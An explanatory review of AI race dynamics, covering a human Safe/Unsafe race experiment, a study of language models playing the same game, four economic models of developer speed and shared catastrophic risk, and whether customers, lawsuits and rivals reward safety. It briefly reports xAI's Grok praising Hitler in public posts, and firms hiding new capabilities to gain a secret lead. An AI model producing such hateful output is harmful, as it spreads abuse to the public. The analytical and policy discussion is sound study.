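In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as technology companies competing in an AI race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

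The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. Players could see their rival's past choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who accepted more risk in a choice of gambles to play differently in the race. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

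The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after they allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups differed in nationality as well as in the size of the risk. In the 10% group, 69% of people came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The payoffs may help to explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe will tie and earn £1.18, but a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. If the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine brings a 10% chance of a setback, and the player would earn about £1.99 on average. If the maximum risk is 10%, the average rises to about £2.18. Players therefore had nearly the same incentive to get slightly ahead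 in every group.

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. These exploratory results are weaker evidence, because researchers who test enough patterns will find some by chance. In their main analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). This figure applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position. For such a player, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

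The size of this effect is uncertain. In a different analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions to a rival's move.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The paper's title therefore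 emphasises falling behind more than the data justify.

The direction does agree with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the trailing team takes fewer precautions than the leader. But the experiment can't test their claim about information, because every player could see how the rival was doing. Testing it would require hiding that information from some pairs.

### Language models in the same race

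In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and which fact about the game best predicted its later choices. The share in brackets is how much the prediction relied on that fact.

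| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Rival's last move (43%), but see below |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap in progress (33%) |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
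| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but people's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, which had little influence on the model's. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is also misleading, because the rival's last move mostly reflected which risk level applied. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, and its rival was a copy that did the same.

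People also varied more than any single model. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fitted three. A simulation that used one of these models in place of many managers would therefore miss much of the variety in human behaviour.

A short instruction to play an executive who loves risk, instead of one who avoids it, raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the human experiment, players' measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. This suggests that the models were following an instruction about how to play rather than showing a stable preference.

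Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Without an assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of rounds when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-loving personality, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so the players that choose it most often tend to end up in the lead, and the higher rate doesn't show that leading increased risk-taking. The same problem makes the human results on race position hard to interpret.

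It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Most of the seven are stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, but several are small, cheap versions, and by December 2026 Anthropic had newer models than the two Claude models in the study.

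### From £5 games to company decisions

Participants in the human experiment received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Larger sums might make people more careful or more competitive, and the experiment can't show which. A setback also cost only the winner's own money, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who had no part in the decision. Some players might have been more careful if an Unsafe choice could have hurt other people.

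Companies also make decisions differently from a single player, who chose between two buttons within two minutes. A release at a large developer involves managers, engineers, lawyers and safety staff, who may disagree. Besides cutting tests, the company can add staff or postpone other work, and it may lose customers if the product fails. Colleagues and customers could restrain a reckless manager, but Google's release of Bard shows that managers can also overrule their reviewers.

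The biggest difference may be that the players knew exactly when their rival had taken a risk, whereas developers see when a rival releases a model but usually not which tests it skipped. Developers may therefore wrongly assume that a rival rushed, and react to that, as they could have done with OpenAI's o3-mini. If companies copy one another as the players seemed to, publishing more about how they tested a model, without revealing more about its abilities, might prevent some of these mistakes.

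The experiment is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for inside companies than for predicting how much testing they will cut. Based on its exploratory results, researchers could check whether managers shorten tests after learning that a rival has done so, even if the rival isn't ahead. A second experiment could be more realistic if accidents hurt both players and each player saw only the other's release dates.

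## How the number of rivals, the prize and shared danger set the pace

Unlike most players in those experiments, AI developers have several rivals and may be competing for an enormous prize, and a catastrophe at one of them could ruin them all. Economists published four models in 2026 that explore these differences. None is based on measurements of how AI companies behave, so they are better for showing which assumptions lead to a race than for predicting how dangerous a real race would be.

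### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They find that if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

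A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every company 1, whoever causes it. Each company spends a share x of its resources on speed. Its chance of winning equals its share of everything the companies spend on speed, and if it wins, the chance of a catastrophe is x. When all N companies choose the same x, each can expect

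(1 − x)/N − x.

The first part is the company's chance of winning safely, and the second is the chance that somebody causes a catastrophe. If each company picks the best x for itself given what the others do, they all choose x = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

| Companies | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Each company's expected payoff | Its payoff if it alone drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
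| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

Extra speed improves a company's chance of winning, but the danger it adds matters only if that company wins, which is unlikely when it has many rivals. In the three-company case, doubling the prize raises the share spent on speed from 25% to 31%.

With four companies, each expects to lose by racing and would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. But a company that drops out alone does even worse, because the other three keep racing and it would still suffer any catastrophe they cause. In their full model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold, which they call the critical market size. Above that size, firms' expected payoff from AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway.

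UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn publicly about the technology while investing billions in it. Asked why firms would still race, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing." Bueno de Mesquita added that companies may support regulation for the same reason, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to give up safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using the theory of when to make an investment that can be postponed. Its "suicide region" is the range in which companies deploy despite a negative expected value. Both models assume that coming first pays much more than coming second, so their agreement is weaker evidence if AI turns out to be an ordinary market with several profitable companies.

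Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes help everyone, including itself, by credibly committing to more safety. In the two-company example, if one company binds itself to spend 10% on speed instead of 20%, the other's best response is to cut its own share to about 15.5%. The chance of a catastrophe then falls from 20% to 13%. The committed company wins less often, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22. Its rival's payoff is much higher, at 0.38, so each company would rather the other made the commitment.

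Limits on chips or other resources can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms compete. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical market size they also make it safer, because firms put enough of the extra into safety, but above that size they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power in a market with few companies could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

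The finding about the number of firms depends heavily on the assumption that the pool of resources is fixed. A new AI company usually brings its own investors, so an additional competitor could increase total spending on both speed and safety. The firms in the model also divide their resources only once, so they can't watch a rival and then slow down in return, which real companies can at least try to do.

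### Releasing first or learning from a rival's mistakes

A company with a finished product has a narrower choice, between releasing it now and testing it for longer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two such firms over two periods. Each firm can release its product at once, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it during the first period and release it in the second if it passes. A firm with a safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays L in liability and then withdraws it. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters.

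If the tests are perfect, waiting costs the two firms nothing overall, and together they earn most by both waiting. Whether they do depends on two amounts. With u for the probability that a product is unsafe, a firm that releases alone without testing can expect to lose uL − (1 − u) in the first period. But it can also expect to gain

δ × (probability that both products are safe) × (k − ½)

in the second, where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. If the gain exceeds the loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. In between, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Two early firms split the market and therefore also split the expected loss, which makes haste cheaper in company.

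Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, liability is 5, both periods count equally, and there is a 72% chance that both products are safe. The loss from releasing alone is then 0.2. The table shows one firm's total expected profit for each combination of choices.

| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | It alone releases early | It waits, rival releases early | Result |
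|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Either both wait or both release early |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.22 | Both release early |

In the middle row, unlike the prisoner's dilemma in the bottom row, both firms are content to wait as long as each believes the other will. A false report that a rival is about to release could make them both hurry, so bad competitor analysis could do real damage. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Google may have been in the middle row before ChatGPT came out, though it had other reasons to wait then and to hurry afterwards.

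Similar technology makes early release more likely. When products share the same strengths and faults, a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, so it has more to gain from moving first. If the risks of the two products were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would be 64% instead of 72%. In the bottom row, the gain from moving first would fall from 0.216 to 0.192, just below the loss of 0.2, and early release would no longer be the best choice regardless of what the rival did. Distillation and published training methods may be making AI models more alike in their strengths and faults.

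Similarity can also make firms wait longer than is in their own interest. If two products are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, each firm can find out whether its own product is safe by watching the other's release. Suppose the chance of danger is 25%, tests catch 70% of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each can expect to earn 0.06. If both release early, each can expect 0.125. If only one releases early, it can expect to lose 0.05, while the firm that waits can expect to earn 0.30. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn less than if both had released early.

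The public might welcome this delay, because the firms would be experimenting on their customers. Choi and colleagues judge this kind of waiting "insufficient" compared with what would maximise the firms' combined earnings. They find that when the harm to society is large, society does best if neither firm releases early, unless later benefits weigh heavily enough.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause does not always stop them from releasing early when they have competitors. If a safe product is worth C to consumers and an unsafe one does D in total harm, a liability of D/(1 + C) gives a firm without competitors the same reasons to wait as society has. With consumer benefits of 3 and harm of 20, that liability is 5, the figure used in the table. In the bottom row, both firms still release early because each is trying to take market share from the other.

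The model's weakest assumption is that people discover within one period that a product is unsafe, and that its maker can then withdraw it without further harm. The assumption fits Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but not open-weight models or a dangerous behaviour that appears once in many thousands of sessions.

### The contest and the hazard externality

In the two-company example at the start, company A takes 3 in sales from B by hurrying and also does 1 in damage to B. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two effects. In the contest for the prize, a developer is tempted to hurry because doing so can win business from others. The hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others. A developer that ignores it hurries more than it would if it bore all of the danger itself.

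Gan studies the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of ability, but it also spends longer with dangerous systems at that level. If a catastrophe happens at any developer, all three lose what they stood to gain.

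The central quantity is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A developer is willing to slow down as long as this value exceeds a hurdle. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is just r, the monthly rate at which later profits count for less. For a developer in a race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain together. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half:

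- The cost of waiting sets the common rule's hurdle at 0.25% a month.
- Each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger it creates, so a month's delay must remove three times as much danger to seem worthwhile. This raises the hurdle to 0.75%.
- A month's delay also gives the two rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds 7.5%.

A racing developer will therefore accept another month of delay only if it removes about 8.3% worth of hazard, 33 times as much as under the common rule. This leads to large differences in speed:

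| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
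| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months even 0.06% of it would be more than all the computing power the developer had at the start. The share is so low partly because the developers' payoff leaves out what they earn from customers along the way, including any extra from better models. Waiting therefore does them little harm beyond delaying the final reward. A company that needed new models to keep its customers would lose much more by waiting 69 months, so the 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a government could persuade companies to accept.

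In Gan's main version, adding developers doesn't change the total danger at a given speed, so each developer's share of that danger shrinks. If each additional developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

The size of the prize has a strong effect. If the prize is a quarter of what the developers stand to gain instead of half, they use about 8% of their computing power for capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it is three quarters, they use the maximum of 95% and the chance is 81%. Halving κ, the advantage of a head start, also lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%. The original value of κ is far from winner-take-all, since a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning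 the prize.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half of their computing power for capability research, and then chose κ to produce that figure. The contest's effect is so large in the results partly because discounting and the hazard externality can't fully explain the assumed speed, so the contest has to explain the rest.

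The share of the danger that the contest explains also depends on which of the two effects one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making developers count all the danger they create closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two effects reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private reason for speed three times its proper weight.

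Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Hurdle for a racing developer, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
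| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

If the assumed chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, a common rule still helps, but it removes 21 percentage points of danger instead of 69, and the hazard externality now matters more than the contest on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed research share, because the other two reasons for speed already push them past it. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. But anyone who thinks the survey figures are about right even for a race can't use this model to show that the contest drives the race.

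### Restraint, publication and audits

In Gan's model, restraint by one developer lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that drop comes from the careful developer no longer adding much danger itself. If its rivals had not slowed, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%.

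Rivals don't always slow down in response. For small changes in speed, they do so only if the prize is large enough compared with what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. With three developers, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and Gan's main example lies exactly on that boundary. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up slightly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a single company's commitment, but they say it helps only sometimes and has to be convincing. A company considering a pause would therefore need to know how its particular rivals would react, and neither model can provide that information.

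If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up all the others, so each would weigh all the danger its work added against the full benefit of earlier arrival. Developers would then voluntarily choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

Complete publication is very different from publishing a model's weights, as Amazon did with Ergo. A company can publish weights months after training the model and keep its newest methods secret. Any delay or withheld research restores part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own. The result explains how secrecy contributes to a race, but for these reasons a government could hardly adopt complete publication as a policy.

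Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. A developer that signs still gains as much from hurrying as before. If audits led every developer to raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the developers would also raise the share they spend on other research from 50% to 75%, all of their remaining computing power, because they would fear speed less as they learned more about safety. With the same safety spending, a common rule on speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

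A fall of 21 percentage points is still larger than the fall from one developer's restraint. It is also hypothetical, since the accord doesn't require any particular level of safety spending. The model also can't show whether the audits would catch a careless developer. Gan's prediction that the accord "will not slow the race" follows almost directly from the assumption that a developer's speed depends only on its own payoff, and not on its reputation or its relations with the government.

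### When danger itself restrains companies

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, so each can respond to what the other does. They add a safety threshold, the level of AI ability that safety research and public institutions can handle at a given time. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk may jump when the firm crosses the threshold and can grow as the firm moves further above it.

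Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B its rival's. If A rises by a small amount, profit grows by α times that amount. If B rises, profit shrinks by β times the increase. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh say that firms race if they always go at top speed, and pace if they advance to the threshold and then move along it together. A firm that falls behind hurries to catch up, and one that is ahead may stop and wait.

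An example with invented numbers shows how danger affects the choice. Suppose that α is 0.10, β is 0.04, the threshold rises at half of top speed, future profits lose 12% of their value a year, and the danger above the threshold is constant. Starting level at the threshold, each firm's future profits are worth the following multiples of its present annual profit:

| Danger above the threshold, per year | If both race | If both pace | What can last |
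|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing |
| 4% | 10.0 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 11.1 | Pacing |

When the danger is 2% a year, both firms are better off racing. Their profits grow by 6% a year if they race and 3% if they pace, and the extra growth outweighs the danger. They therefore face no dilemma and have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down. But the danger adds up to about 18% over ten years, and the firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger that is "low" in this model can be far more than the public would accept.

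At 4%, both firms would rather pace, and pacing can last because if one firm starts racing, its rival will immediately race too. Racing can also last, because if one firm is going to race anyway, the danger exists regardless and the other would only lose profits by holding back. The firms therefore need to trust each other, as in the middle row of Choi and colleagues' example.

When the danger from racing is 6%, a firm can't credibly threaten to race whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, the firm will be alone in front, where racing adds 5% a year to its profits compared with pacing but brings that 6% danger, so it will do better to wait at the threshold. The rival can work this out in advance and stop first, confident that the other firm will stop too.

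When the danger is constant, the boundaries between the three cases are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 3% and 5% in the example. Both rise with α, so firms that gain more from their own progress will race despite greater danger. Both fall as g rises, because firms gain less from racing when the threshold moves quickly. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress also favours pacing when the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, but that a race is still possible even if safety progress is almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

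Gan's conclusion about voluntary restraint therefore differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because of timing. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because each developer gains by breaking it and rivals can't respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and if the danger is great enough, this keeps both of them slow without government intervention.

The model's weakest part is the threshold. In the model, both firms can see the threshold and agree on where it is, but real developers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how good their safeguards are. A company that places the threshold higher than its rivals do will look to them as if it had broken away. The threshold also rises regardless of how much the firms spend on safety, so a firm can't use a pause to make its technology safe sooner.

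### Hidden progress and the older result on information

Pacing depends on each firm quickly noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that can hide a new capability for a fixed time before deploying it. If the delay is three months and the threshold rises at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races gains one and a half months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then go at top speed, but it can't catch up while the first firm does the same. A longer delay allows a larger secret lead, which makes cheating more tempting. Delays of this length are realistic, as Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

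This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that shared knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, because competitors in the two models can do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can't use the information to respond to a rival later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so they can check on each other and respond if one suddenly speeds up. Each firm knows this before it decides whether to cheat.

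Both results can therefore be right. More openness is likely to increase danger between closely matched companies that don't intend to slow down, but to reduce it between companies that would rather pace but don't trust each other. If the danger is too low to restrain the firms, as in the first row of the example, openness will not lead them to pace. Companies could ease this trade-off by sharing information that is more useful for checking than for racing. For instance, an inspector could confirm that a developer had stayed within an agreed limit on training without reporting how good its newest model was.

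### How the models compare

The four models agree most about the prize. In all of them, a larger reward for being first, or for getting ahead, leads to more speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms, so their model can't show how the number of competitors affects speed. The other three models differ on that effect.

| Model | Adding a competitor | Enlarging the prize | Revealing capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
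| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed and danger, if total resources stay the same | More speed in the simplified example | Not covered |
| Choi and colleagues | A second firm can cause early release or make both firms wait | A larger first-mover advantage makes early release more likely | Not covered, but a rival's safety record can be worth waiting for |
| Gan | More danger in every case calculated, and usually more speed | More speed and danger | Publishing all findings at once slows developers to the pace of a common rule |
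| Fudenberg and Koh | Not covered | A larger profit from a firm's own progress favours racing, at least when the danger is constant | Earlier disclosure makes pacing easier to sustain |

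## When customers and markets reward safety

A company can win business by being safer than its rivals, if customers can tell the difference and care about it. Those economic models mostly leave this out and treat safety as something that slows a company down. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a precaution, benefits from it, and so gives competitors a reason to copy it. As an example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that Anthropic's research into what happens inside models had attracted talented people, and that other companies then set up similar teams.

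### What has to be true

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, drew on earlier economic research to describe several conditions for a company that cares only about profit to make its products safe (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). The company has to know how safe its product is. Buyers have to know too, either before they buy or from the harm they see afterwards, and they have to avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. Failures have to hurt the company through lawsuits, new regulation or damage to its reputation. And the company has to expect to deal with the same customers and regulators long enough for these consequences to matter.

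Even when customers reward safety, the market mainly protects buyers and sellers. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. The fault could have hurt pedestrians as well as drivers, but pedestrians don't choose which car a driver buys.

For AI products, the conditions hold much better for some kinds of safety than for others:

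| Condition | Reliability and privacy | Protecting outsiders from misuse or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can measure it | Fairly well | Poorly, especially for rare behaviour |
| Buyers can see it | Often, in their own work and contracts | Hardly at all |
| Buyers benefit from it | Yes | Little more than anyone else |
| Failures cost the developer | Yes, in lost customers | Only up to what it can pay |

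A business that uses a model to answer its customers' emails will notice wrong answers within days. It can't see whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and even if it could, it would have little reason to pay for a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, spread evenly over 8 billion people, and costs each of 100,000 business customers $1,000 a year. The safeguard is worth ten times what it costs. But a customer with 1,000 employees would be paying $1,000 to protect them from $125 of expected harm, so it would save money by choosing a supplier without the safeguard.

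### What buyers pay for

Privacy is the clearest case of customers getting what they wanted. Samsung banned ChatGPT on company devices in May 2023 after employees had pasted confidential code into it, and several banks had already restricted it. That August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise and promised not to train its models on business customers' data. Companies now expect this promise from any serious supplier.

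Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A 2024 Menlo Ventures survey of 600 US companies seems to support him. Buyers who had changed language models cited security and safety most often as a reason (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). However, Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the survey combined security and safety in one answer, so a buyer worried about data leaks would have chosen it even if it didn't care about biological weapons.

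The evidence from customers in 2026 is less encouraging. Anthropic got the best grade in the AI Safety Index in July, but Mowshowitz thinks it then struggled against OpenAI and others for three months. Its revenue still grew by 45%. He attributes the struggles to the quality of its models, since many people disliked recent versions of Claude Opus and found OpenAI's Astra impressive, and partly to Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data. Any credit customers gave Anthropic for its grade didn't outweigh these complaints.

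The US Department of Defense, a very large customer, has been even less interested in safety. On 8 July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Six days later the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It had presumably negotiated them before the incident, but it still went ahead. Early in 2026 the department punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The punishment was the supply-chain designation that Anthropic is fighting in court.

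Consumers took Anthropic's side in that dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US ranking of free apps, and the data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped 295% on 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. This is good evidence that many people will choose a developer because it refuses to do something. But they were responding to front-page news about war and surveillance, and nobody has seen a similar shift towards whichever company runs the longest safety tests.

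Anthropic also uses safety to appeal to investors. On the cover of its S-1, it links its status as a public benefit corporation to its commitment to AI safety. A public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. But Anthropic also lists its reputation for safety as a risk in the filing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to like a safety-minded company only if safety did not cost too much.

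Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises the filing for including little about risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public. Much of the imbalance comes from securities law, which exists to protect people who buy shares.

### What rivals copy

Competitors copied Anthropic's safety framework. OpenAI published its own three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Customers may have had little to do with this, though. The British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made further promises in Seoul. If strict frameworks had won many customers, developers would also have had a good reason to keep them strict. But reviewers for the AI Safety Index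 found that four leading companies have weakened or removed promises to pause, and companies can copy a rival's exceptions as well as its precautions.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, ran its own tests and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. But it judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall.

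Results like these give buyers a safety comparison by someone other than the seller, which they usually lack. Each company had a reason to look hard for faults in the other's product, and Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable because it came from a competitor. However, the companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay a release. Each company also chose which tests to run, and it is unclear whether any customer changed supplier because of the results.

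### Lawsuits and shareholders

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm that would not drive away many customers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. OpenAI may already have been planning some of these controls, but the suit and its publicity gave the company a strong reason to act quickly.

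The threat of a lawsuit works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares a possible AI disaster with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October would cover less than 1% of that.

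This limit can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It saves the public $1.6 billion on average. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to its owners, half of what it costs. Lawfare still argues that lawsuits have an important but subsidiary role while there is little regulation. Companies may also take the precaution for other reasons. Askell and colleagues stress that people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

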